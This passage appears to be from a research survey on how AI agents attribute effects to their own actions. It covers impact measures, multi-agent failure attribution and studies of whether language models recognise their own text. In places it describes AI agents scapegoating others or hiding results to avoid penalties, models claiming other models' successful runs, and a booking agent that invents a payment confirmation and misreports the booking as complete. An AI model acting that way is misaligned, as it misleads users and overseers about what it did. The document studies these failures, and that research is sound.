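
An agent moves a vase from a high shelf to a low table. A person who could never have reached the shelf then smashes the vase. The vase would still be whole if the agent had left it alone, so by the but-for test the agent caused the breakage. But the person chose to break it. When the sync program in the shared folder reacts to something the agent did, no one objects to counting the result as the agent's doing. People react to the agent too, and an impact measure has to either count the results of their reactions as the agent's effects or leave them out.

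Alexander Turner, who introduced attainable utility preservation with his colleagues, analysed this problem in 2018. He made it as easy as possible by assuming that the agent can identify everyone else, predict them perfectly and list the effects of any plan. The only remaining question is which effects the agent should be penalised for.

### Subtracting the agent but not the person

Turner started with a single choice. Write effects(H, M) for everything that happens, at once or later, if the person does H and the agent does M. The penalty covers

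effects(H, M) − effects(H, nothing).

Suppose the agent can press a button that razes a city or a button that does nothing. Subtracting the second outcome from the first identifies the razed city as the agent's effect. This works because the person has no chance to react.

Next, suppose the agent and the person both act repeatedly, and their options and the effects of those options never change. The agent presses button A, and the person sees this and presses button B. Had the agent done nothing, the person would have pressed nothing either, so the simple subtraction attributes the effects of both buttons to the agent, without accounting for the person's change of mind. Turner's repair removes the agent's actions but keeps the person's actions as they would be after seeing the agent's real behaviour. The effects of B then appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. Halpern's definition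 of actual cause also holds facts fixed in this way.

The fix fails in the general case, where what people can do depends on what has already happened. If we hold the person's swing fixed but put the vase back on the shelf, the swing hits nothing. The vase breaks only in the world where the agent acted, so the agent is still penalized for the breakage.

Turner therefore went through the plan step by step. At each step, the agent compares a simulated future in which it takes that step and then stops with one in which it stops just before. Both include what the person has done so far but not what the person chooses later. Moving the vase breaks nothing by itself, and by the time the person swings, the vase is on the table in both simulations, so the breakage cancels out. This comparison alone would penalize an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it, because the vase breaks in the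 simulation that stops after the push. The penalty therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same moment, when the agent carries out its whole plan.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

This last version clears the agent of breaking the vase, which seems right if the person just felt like smashing it. But it would also clear an agent that had threatened the person until they did it. Turner called the general problem a trade-off between clinginess, where an agent treats everyone's effects as its own and tries to prevent them, and scapegoating, where an agent escapes its penalty by having others do the damage.

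1. An impact measure penalises an agent for the changes in the world that it attributes to the agent.
2. When people react to the agent, the measure either attributes the results to the agent or does not.
3. If it does, the agent can lower its penalty by keeping people from reacting.
4. If it does not, the agent can do damage at no cost by getting people to do it.
5. So any such measure encourages either clinginess or scapegoating.

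The third premise can cause problems even when other agents respond well. An agent tasked with finding a cure for cancer would be penalized for every person the cure saved, so it would do best to find the cure and tell no one.

Victoria Krakovna, whose work on baselines appeared in the same year, questioned this premise in a discussion with Turner. She pointed out that keeping everyone from acting is itself an enormous change, so an agent penalized for people's reactions might simply learn not to influence them unduly. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping people" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset. He considered penalizing every departure from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but saw that this would tie the world to one particular history. That history might also be odd, since people who saw an idle AI could easily conclude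 that the design had failed and build a different one. Krakovna added that this penalty would bring back offsetting. If the agent deflected an asteroid that would have wiped people out, everything they did afterwards would depart from the baseline, giving the agent a reason to undo the rescue.

She suspected that the real trade-off was between offsetting and manipulation. Comparing with inaction since the start of the run discourages manipulation but rewards offsetting, while the stepwise comparison does the reverse. She wondered whether the two comparisons could be combined. She also objected that the stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Turner conceded that this was true of his analysis as written, but said both simulations should keep running, as inaction rollouts do. He agreed that modeling effects that travel through very complicated processes asks a lot of an agent.

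Turner soon gave up the first premise. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, also from 2018, he argued that it was a mistake to think about effects on the world at all. Attainable utility preservation looks at what the agent can still achieve, which a smashed vase reduces no matter who smashed it. Turner concluded that the agent gains nothing by scapegoating. He also thought it had no general reason to be clingy, because the baseline updates as events happen and doing nothing is never penalized.

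The first conclusion is sound as long as the auxiliary rewards reflect the loss. The second is weaker, because a measure that penalizes the agent for losses it causes through other people relies on the third premise, and so gives the agent an incentive to keep people from reacting. The same post lists clinginess and concealment among the ways to game the penalty. To prevent them, Turner relied on an extra check that every action must bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. He expected this to work but had not proved it.

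### Is there a neutral line between coercing and influencing?

The second premise offers another way out, because a measure could attribute only some reactions to the agent. An agent that forces someone to break a vase at gunpoint would be penalized for it, and one that merely gave someone the idea would not. Turner doubted that anyone could draw this line without relying on human values. He imagined four ways an agent could lead to a small forest fire in California that would not have happened without it: the agent lights the fire itself, persuades someone to light it, predictably but unintentionally provokes someone into lighting it, or brings it about through a long chain of events.

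One candidate is how much the agent raised the probability that the person would act. Threatening someone with a gun raises it a great deal, but so does truthfully shouting that the building is on fire. Another is whether the agent took options away from the person. A threat does, since the person can no longer refuse and leave unharmed, but so does a locked door on a building site, and a lie may leave every option open. A third is intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, which depends on whether the agent would still have acted if its action had no effect on what the person did. This test picks out the gunman and the liar, but also anyone who makes an honest argument in order to convince.

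The honest argument differs from the lie because people are entitled not to be deceived or threatened, which is a value judgement. Impact measures may still be useful if they rely on that judgement. They are useful because they promise to be easier than teaching an agent everything people care about, and a short list of forbidden means, such as threats and lies, would still be much easier than that. But impact measures were meant to replace this kind of list.

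### How much of the effect ran through someone else

One can measure how much of an action's effect passed through other people without deciding who should be held responsible for it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use the example of an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the patient dies, and an analysis finds that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This may be because E was the better treatment, or because E was so poor a choice that the clinician would have overridden it with a treatment that would have saved the patient.

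Their measure separates the two by comparing three worlds.

1. The AI recommends E. Note what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. Note what the AI does from then on.
3. The AI recommends C, the clinician acts as in the first world, and the AI's later actions are those of the second.

The clinician-specific effect is the probability of survival in the third world minus that in the second. Suppose recommending E would have given the patient a 90% chance of survival. If this is because the clinician would have overridden E with a good treatment, the clinician gives that treatment in the third world too, and the effect is 0.9. If the clinician would have let E stand, then in the third world they let C stand, the patient dies, and the effect is 0.

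An older tool, the path-specific effect, switches off some arrows in the causal graph and compares only two worlds. Its simplest version always gives 0 for a clinician who looks at the patient but never at the AI's recommendation. This is wrong because the AI's first treatment changes the patient's condition, which changes what the clinician does next. Switching one arrow back on fixes this error, but the result can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides anything.

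Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a sepsis simulator. In runs where the patient died, they looked for single actions whose replacement would have had at least an 80% chance of averting the death. The clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions shrank as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and it reached 0 when the clinician never overrode the AI. The path-specific effect stayed above 0 even then. At a trust level of 0.6, where 1 is complete trust, close to 40% of the AI actions identified this way had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, most of the AI's apparent mistake depended on how the clinician would have responded to a different action by the AI.

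These figures depend on the assumption that increasing the random noise behind a variable can only move its value in one direction along a fixed order. The researchers didn't know the right order for the sepsis simulator, but five other randomly chosen orders gave similar patterns. In a second environment, where they knew the right order, some wrong orders caused large errors.

### Dividing a joint outcome

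Suppose the clean-up agent moves the budget spreadsheet into a folder called "Old", and the colleague then empties "Old" without looking. The move alone would have led to 20 minutes of searching, and emptying the folder alone would have wasted no time. Together they waste 100 minutes, because someone has to rebuild the spreadsheet.

The Shapley value, which Li and colleagues used to divide credit among one agent's own actions, can also divide a loss among several agents. With two agents there are only two orders to average over, so with v for the loss,

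agent's share = ½ [v(agent) − 0] + ½ [v(both) − v(colleague)] = ½ × 20 + ½ × 100 = 60,

colleague's share = ½ [v(colleague) − 0] + ½ [v(both) − v(agent)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 80 = 40.

The shares add up to the 100 minutes lost. Plain counterfactual impact, which is the difference between the world with an action and the world without it, gives 100 − 0 = 100 for the agent and 100 − 20 = 80 for the colleague. These add up to 180 minutes, although only 100 were lost. (The degree of responsibility doesn't add up either, since the loss of the file depended on each of them and both get 1.)

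Defenders of plain counterfactual impact reply that there is no paradox, because nobody has a reason to add the two figures. One compares the real world with a world without the agent's move, and the other with a world without the colleague's. Their joint effect is the difference between the real world and one where neither acted, which is 100. Defenders also have a strong argument about decisions. If the agent knows that the colleague is about to empty the folder, and can prevent the whole loss with a check that takes 70 minutes, the check is worth making because it saves 100 minutes. An agent that counted only its Shapley share of 60 would skip it.

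Counting the full difference also seems to lead people astray in some cases. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund one project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each can count all 15 units as their own and prefer it to a separate project. But the two separate projects would do 20 units in total. With Shapley shares, each counts only 7.5 units for the joint project, so both choose the separate projects. The defenders answer that Alice has miscalculated. If she had turned the joint project down, Bob would have funded his own, so joining reduced the total by 5 units.

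That answer is right, but it requires Alice to predict what Bob would have done. The mistake came from treating his choice as fixed. Counterfactual impact is a better guide to a decision than the Shapley value when the agent can make that prediction. The Shapley value is suited to splitting a bill afterwards, but even then it doesn't account for who could have foreseen the loss.

### Which agent broke the team's run?

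Developers increasingly split a task among several language-model agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a coder. When the team fails, they want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition: a step is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting all the agents continue from there, would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test, with the earliest step chosen if several qualify. The first agent to go wrong is therefore blamed for everything its teammates did as a result, even if one of them could have caught the mistake.

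Zhang and colleagues created the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025, with failure logs from 127 systems, some generated by algorithms and others designed by people. Each log is labeled with the agent at fault and the decisive step, and a language model has to identify both by reading the log. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Zhang and colleagues reported finding the right step in 25.5% of the logs from algorithm-generated systems and 8.8% of those from human-designed ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. A model with only 8 billion parameters did better after training on failures whose causes its makers had established by replaying runs and injecting faults.

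Accuracy has since risen a good deal, as the table shows. In every row except the last, the models judged the log without having the correct answer to the team's task.

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | Who&When, hand-built | 59.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | Who&When, hand-built | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | Who&When, hand-built | 63.8% | 29.3% |
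| Claude Opus 5, step by step | Who&When, generated | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | Who&When, generated | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| BLADE | Average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| ASCon, trained for the task | Its own test set | 81.6% | 63.9% |

The GPT-4o figures come from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which concludes that a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason. Naming the agent is much easier because a hand-built team has fewer than six agents on average. The four Opus 5 rows are from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), whose method maps how the agents and steps affect one another. The map mattered more than the model, since replacing Opus 5 with the older DeepSeek-V3.2 only lowered step accuracy on the generated systems from 55.2% to 53.2%. The last two rows are from *BLADE*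 (2026) and *ASCon* (2026), which used different logs, so the table doesn't show that either method is better than influence graphs.

Some of this accuracy may not reflect an understanding of causes. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) found that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so a judge that always picked an early step would get some right without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports scores as the gain over a guess based on position alone. The bias differs between benchmarks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which has 486 human-labeled failed runs, critical errors often come in the middle or later.

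The labels themselves are open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the poor early results to the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation, and found that models identify a range of reasonable explanations when sampled several times. In contrast, *TRAJDEBUG* reports that at least two of its three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of programming runs. This suggests that the annotators were consistent, but people can agree on one error even when correcting a different one would also have prevented the failure.

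*Who&When Pro* (July 2026) gets its labels by intervention. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error. The labels are much stronger evidence of causation than an annotator's reading of a log. They still depend partly on chance, because language models choose their words partly at random, and a second continuation without the error might also have failed. Injected errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

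For a failure that occurred naturally, the equivalent test is to go back to the suspect step, correct it and run the team again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) requires such a test before anyone attributes a failure to an agent's history. Developers can run it, preferably several times, when the whole team is software in a sandbox. If one member is a clinician or a colleague, developers can't return that person to the moment before the error and have to rely on a model of how the person would have responded.

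## Whether language models know which outputs are theirs

A language-model agent acts by writing text. The command that ran the clean-up script appears in the trajectory alongside text from the user, the tools and other programs. To work out how it changed the folder, the agent first has to know which text it wrote.

The software that runs a language model normally labels each stretch of text as the user's turn, a tool's output or the model's own turn. But the model's turn can contain text it didn't write, because a developer can insert words there (a "prefill") or hand a half-finished job from one model to another. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can recognise their own text when the labels don't show who wrote it.

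### Evidence or action

Most of a language model's training gives it no reason to learn which outputs are its own. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word of text that others wrote. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that its predictions never affect what it reads next, so it has no effects to learn about. The text it reads is also evidence about the world, since someone who writes that a meeting is on Tuesday probably knows when it is. But when a model generates the same sentence, it may have picked Tuesday at random.

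Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog showed what happens when a model treats its own choice as an expert's. In another of their examples, the error persists despite contrary evidence. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model trained on recordings of the expert now plays without knowing which arm is best, so each arm has a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

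If the model treats the pull as the expert's, it multiplies the initial chance by the probability of the pull and the probability of losing:

P(3 is best | pull 3, no win) = (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probabilities of the pull drop out:

P(3 is best | do(pull 3), no win) = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08.

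The error makes the model more confident in arm 3 after a loss, when it should become less confident, so the model is more likely to pull that arm again. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 pulls with this error, and ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs without it.

In a conversation, the hidden variable is anything human writers know or intend that isn't available to the model. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers, although the customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. As with the prize and the frog, the error arises only when the answer is hidden. An agent that has just listed a folder's contents won't make this error, but one that guesses what an unopened folder contains may later treat its guess as fact.

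Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word from the model and the same word from someone else as two different symbols. Turn markers make a similar distinction if training teaches the model to use them and nobody has prefilled its turn.

In the standard design, a language model's internal state depends only on the text so far, so the state is the same whether the model picked the last word or somebody inserted the same word. The model keeps no record of its choice except the word itself, unlike an animal, whose efference copy records the command it sent. Without reliable markers, the model can therefore recognise its own text only by judging how likely it would have been to write it.

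### How earlier replies affect later ones

Text in a model's own turn influences what it writes next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Switching the first answer from "No" to "Yes" changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, which was very small. The direction of the change wasn't stable. In one model, the second answer moved the same way as the first in 12% of pairs under one set of instructions and in 81% under another.

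This influence isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the main instructions, the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult. An adult's first answer is evidence about their second, so a model playing that adult should use it to stay consistent.

The influence is more obviously harmful in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and found that more early errors led to more later ones. One explanation is that the model infers from the errors what kind of writer it is continuing. When Qwen3 models could reason before answering, earlier errors no longer had this effect, even if every earlier answer was wrong. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples, some from GPT-5.2, in which mistakes in a model's earlier replies carried over into later ones. Leaving the earlier replies out of the conversation prevented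 these repeated mistakes.

None of these experiments shows that authorship matters to the model. Armstrong and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* both put answers the models hadn't necessarily given into the models' turns, and the models responded to them anyway.

### Lower entropy on its own text

G. and Lindsey looked for signs of recognition in how certain a model is about the next word. They measured this with entropy,

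H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is its probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Models that had been through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had entropy three to four times lower on their own text than on other text.

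Some of that difference could arise because a chatbot's replies are easy to predict. To test this, G. and Lindsey had five models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts, and then had every model read all the answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers were easier to predict in general, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

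The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It was also missing in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only been pretrained. That comparison is weak because the text treated as the base model's own was written by the post-trained version. A better test used versions of OLMo-3 32B from each stage of its training, and each version read text it had written itself.

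| Stage of training | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No clear difference |
| Then imitation of example replies | Lower, but only in the assistant's turn |
| Then training on preferred and rejected replies | Lower everywhere |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

This order fits poorly with the idea that models learn to recognise their text by experiencing its consequences, because the effect appeared during imitation, when the model was still learning from text it hadn't generated. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the assistant's replies makes a model more confident in that role, so it predicts its own words better, which further increases its confidence.

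The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, so their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30 nats. If the model writes the next word itself, the average surprise is

0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33,

which is the same as the entropy. If the writer is someone who uses the two words equally often, the average is 1.20. Over a few sentences, such differences give a foreign writer away. G. and Lindsey found patterns of internal activity that track surprise, and showed that pushing the model towards the high-surprise patterns raised its entropy and pushing it towards the low-surprise ones reduced it.

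A model could respond to surprise in this way without representing that it wrote the text. Passages it has memorised also give low entropy, and it didn't write those. The entropy results therefore show that a model behaves differently after its own text, which is knowledge in the sense of use, but not that it can say the text is its own.

### Asking the model who wrote it

G. and Lindsey tested this separately. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply for it with the prefill "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether the start of its reply was a prefill. Across five subject areas, including food, it gave the correct answer a probability of 56–99%.

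The researchers then changed the stored request after the reply was complete, replacing the model's internal activity for "Think of a food" with its activity for "Describe haggis" so that the reply fit the request. The probability the model gave to a prefill dropped below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the other. In all eight areas they tried, the opposite swap made the model disown replies it had written freely, though in some areas this depended on when they made the swap.

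To report whether it wrote a reply, the model therefore compares the reply with something it stored while reading the request, probably its plan for answering. It makes this comparison only when it has to report. To test whether surprise was involved, G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the swap into two parts. The part in the patterns for surprise and entropy did not change the report, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The model thus reports authorship through a different mechanism from the one that gives it lower entropy on its own text.

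In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the same model one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. The model put the probability at 85–88% for its own summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people and for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. The famous texts had very low entropy, so the model can't be relying on low entropy alone.

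The model was less accurate about text it had written in character. It gave an 89% probability that it had written its librarian summaries, but 5% for its pirate summaries. When playing the pirate, it gave a 97% probability that it had written a dragon's summaries, but when playing the dragon, it gave 30% for the pirate's. It also claimed summaries by its own base version about as readily as its own. It seems to recognise the voice of the character it is playing, usually the default assistant, which is an unreliable guide to which system wrote the text.

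*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on one another's text. When asked whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no if it had written one text in ten. When asked which of the ten models wrote a text, they did about as well as chance. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls the question contested because earlier studies found recognition above chance. Differences in the comparison texts may explain part of the disagreement, since a chatbot's writing is easier to tell from a journalist's than from another chatbot's.

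### A planted intention

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models check a reply against an earlier intention. The researcher shows the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Before the model can answer, he inserts a random word, such as "bread", as its reply, then asks whether it meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

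Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the model's internal activity pattern for bread while it processed the sentence. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with three checks.

- Planting the pattern for an unrelated word tested whether any disturbance would do. The match with the inserted word turned out to matter.
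- Planting the pattern for bread after the reply, while the model read the question about what it had meant, did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence tested whether the planted pattern had simply overwritten the text.

The result resembles the comparator account, with the model's earlier activity as the prediction and the reply as the sensation. Timing mattered, as it did for Wegner and Wheatley's students. The model also made the same mistake as the students. It treated a match as proof of authorship, and so identified a word that someone else had inserted as its own.

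Lindsey notes that the model could instead work out afresh, from the sentence, what it would have said, without consulting an intention. The planted pattern might make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" would look like a sensible reply. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because the words of the sentence could stay intact while their associations changed. Lindsey proposes only that the model has a circuit that checks how well a reply agrees with earlier activity, not a general ability to inspect its own thoughts.

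Other work also suggests that models can use their earlier states, but only with certain prompts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) planted concepts in the stored activity of an open model and asked whether it noticed. When the prompt explained how a model might detect this, the model reported the planting in 39.9% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Without the explanation, planting had almost no effect on its answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated another of Lindsey's experiments, in which models have to notice a planted thought, and found that the results in open models depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

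### Preferences that the model doesn't have

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used everyday preferences to test whether models recognize text in their own turns that they didn't write. If a model always prefers indie games to blockbusters, it has reason to suspect that it didn't write praise for blockbusters that appears in its turn. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 harmless questions about such preferences. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

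They then inserted text in favour of the other option. The text was either a passage of reasoning, the opening of a reply or a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of its previous text was its own. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of insertions that the model identifies and the share of untouched text that it correctly claims. Opus 4.5 did best on inserted reasoning, with

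½ × (35.2% + 100%) = 67.6%.

It never mistook its own text for an insertion, but it missed nearly two thirds of the insertions and identified only 9% of the complete earlier replies. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified almost no insertions of any kind.

These figures partly measure how inclined a model is to report an insertion. The standard question required an immediate answer. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose to 96%.

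The tested model had itself written the inserted passages, on instructions, in a separate conversation. The correct answer was that it hadn't written them in the current conversation, and it had to rely on clues to work this out. When Opus 4.5 explained why it rejected inserted reasoning, it mentioned an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly a visible tag marking the reasoning. It seldom writes such a tag in reply to a casual question. When it explained why it rejected inserted openings, it mostly mentioned their voice.

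Changing the passages' style confirmed that style affects detection. When the passages imitated five of Opus 4.5's real replies, the share that the model identified as not its own fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for openings. Opus 4.5 rejected 93% of passages rewritten in pirate dialect, while Qwen3 Coder rejected 0.1%.

A model can also reject a position inserted into its reasoning without noticing that someone else wrote it. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference after 48.6% of inserted passages of reasoning, a larger share than it identified as inserted. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, it rejected the inserted position 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy in identifying the insertion was 52.7%, close to chance. It sometimes treated the inserted text as its own mistake. For example, after an inserted reply that it was immoral to wake a niece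 for school, it gave the opposite answer and added that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. The models almost never remarked on the replacement unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6 ever did. When asked directly, several could distinguish replaced turns from original ones better than chance. But the conversations came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written the original turns either. The direct questions therefore measured whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit its surroundings, which depends less on self-knowledge than recognizing its own writing would.

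### Claiming the successful runs

The test closest to an agent's real situation used complete trajectories. Six models worked through coding tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats. Each then read trajectories by itself and by the others, and judged whether the assistant's messages were its own. The table shows balanced accuracy when the question included an explanation of how insertion works and what signs to look for. Chance is 50%, and the Claude models didn't have to distinguish themselves from one another.

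| Model | Coding tasks | Other agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 63.2% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.2% | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.0% | 49.7% | 50.8% |

Opus 4.6 was best at recognising its own work on coding tasks, while GPT-5.2 was best on chats, which suggests that these models don't have a general ability to recognise their own work. The wording of the question mattered as much as the model. When the question didn't mention that anyone might have inserted text, Opus 4.6 scored only 52.7% on the coding tasks. These two were the newest models tested, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so current models may do better.

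Some of the successes came from hidden tags rather than anything to do with authorship. The software that reloaded the trajectories had added the tags to GPT-5.2's messages, where the models could see them but people using the ordinary viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for saying that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on coding tasks.

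The most troubling clue was whether a coding run had solved the task, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the runs that had. In one case, Gemini claimed a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test, saying "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 had a different bias on the same tasks. Under the original wording of the question, it disowned most of its own successful runs along with other models' runs.

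A model can reasonably be slightly more willing to claim successful runs as its own than failed ones. Suppose it solves 60% of its tasks, the other models solve 40% of theirs, and half of the runs it reads are its own. Then it wrote 60% of the successful runs but only 40% of the failed ones. Wang and colleagues don't test whether the bias is larger than differences in ability would justify. They suggest that models may confuse who wrote a run with who deserves credit for it. That mistake is about whose actions they were, which differs from judging one's own actions leniently.

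Even if an agent has good reason to treat success as a sign that an output is its own, doing so would hinder it when it has to find out what damage it did. It most needs to recognise its failed runs, and this clue would make it less likely to claim them. In the shared folder, such an agent would readily claim the neatly sorted files but hesitate over the missing spreadsheet, though the same script was responsible for both.

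## Whether language-model agents know what their actions did

The clean-up agent may correctly recognise the command that ran the script as its own and still not know what the script did to the shared folder, because the command records only what the agent asked for. An agent that works on files, web pages and databases can be wrong about what its actions did in at least four ways.

| Error | What the agent believes | What is true |
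|---|---|---|
| Believing that an action worked when it did not | The budget spreadsheet is now in the archive | The copy command failed |
| Missing a change it made | The script removed only old drafts | The script also removed the spreadsheet |
| Claiming a change someone else made | The script removed the spreadsheet | The sync program removed it |
| Misjudging scope or reversibility | The deletion affects one folder, and a backup can undo it | The deletion also reached the backup |

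Here, an agent "believes" that a file is in the archive if it goes on to act or write as though it were. The errors can also occur together, as when an agent blames the sync program for its own deletion and so misses a change it made.

### Finding the figure one controls

*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a basic form of the ability. A model has to reach a goal in a grid without being told how the world works or which figure it controls. People solve the task by first finding out which figure is theirs and then heading for the goal.

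Suppose an agent controls one of four figures, and the other three each move in one of four directions at random. The agent moves right and looks for a figure that went right. The chance that at least one other figure also went right is 58% (1 − (3/4)³). The chance that another figure has matched every move falls to 18% after two moves (1 − (15/16)³) and 5% after three. A few deliberate moves are therefore enough for the agent to identify its figure, provided that it compares its own moves with each figure's.

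GPT-4o and o3 did this almost optimally, but o4-mini did not. Both o3 and o4-mini are OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. The paper connects o3's success with more advanced training methods, such as backtracking. But with so few models, the difference could also come from size, since o4-mini is smaller than o3.

The task is also easier than the one in the folder because the agent can press another key and watch again, whereas the spreadsheet disappeared only once.

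### When nothing happened

Agents often assume that an action has worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to message several colleagues at a simulated company about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command is wrong and Mike's conversation stays open. The agent can see this in its next observation, but it carries on as though the page had changed and sends Mark's password to Mike.

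To make such failures repeatable, Zhang and colleagues froze runs at points where a mistake was likely. They gave each model the instructions, the history and the latest observation, and examined its next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action was based on something made up. One group of cases covers unexpected transitions, in which the environment doesn't change as it should after an action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on these, acting on something made up in 20.5% of cases. The rate was 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for GPT-4o and 56.4% for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

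Missing information can't explain these failures, because the researchers kept only cases where the observation was enough for a correct decision. The percentages are less informative about ordinary work, because the cases come from situations where agents had already gone wrong. The judge's scores also matched human annotators' scores on only 76% of a sample, and the models are at least a year old.

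A more recent case shows how one such belief can lead to further actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three unnamed models on 12 everyday tasks. In one task, the agent had to book flights on a website and enter them in a calendar. One run went as follows.

1. The agent clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool replied that it should take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited.
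2. It wrote that it could see an alert saying that the payment was complete. No tool output contained this alert.
3. It gave the command for closing an alert. The next snapshot still showed the payment form and the "Pay" button.
4. It clicked something else, again waited without taking a snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details.
5. It created two real calendar events with flight numbers, times and a reservation number, marked the flights as confirmed, and told the user that the booking was complete.

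The run shows that the agent had no evidence of a payment, not that the payment failed. But the agent ignored the snapshot in the third step, which was evidence against its belief. The flight task was also the only one in which Baek and colleagues found agents that showed explicit awareness of being in a simulation. An agent that thinks a website is fake might play along and describe the page it expects. This explanation fits the invented alert better than it fits the calendar entries, which were real.

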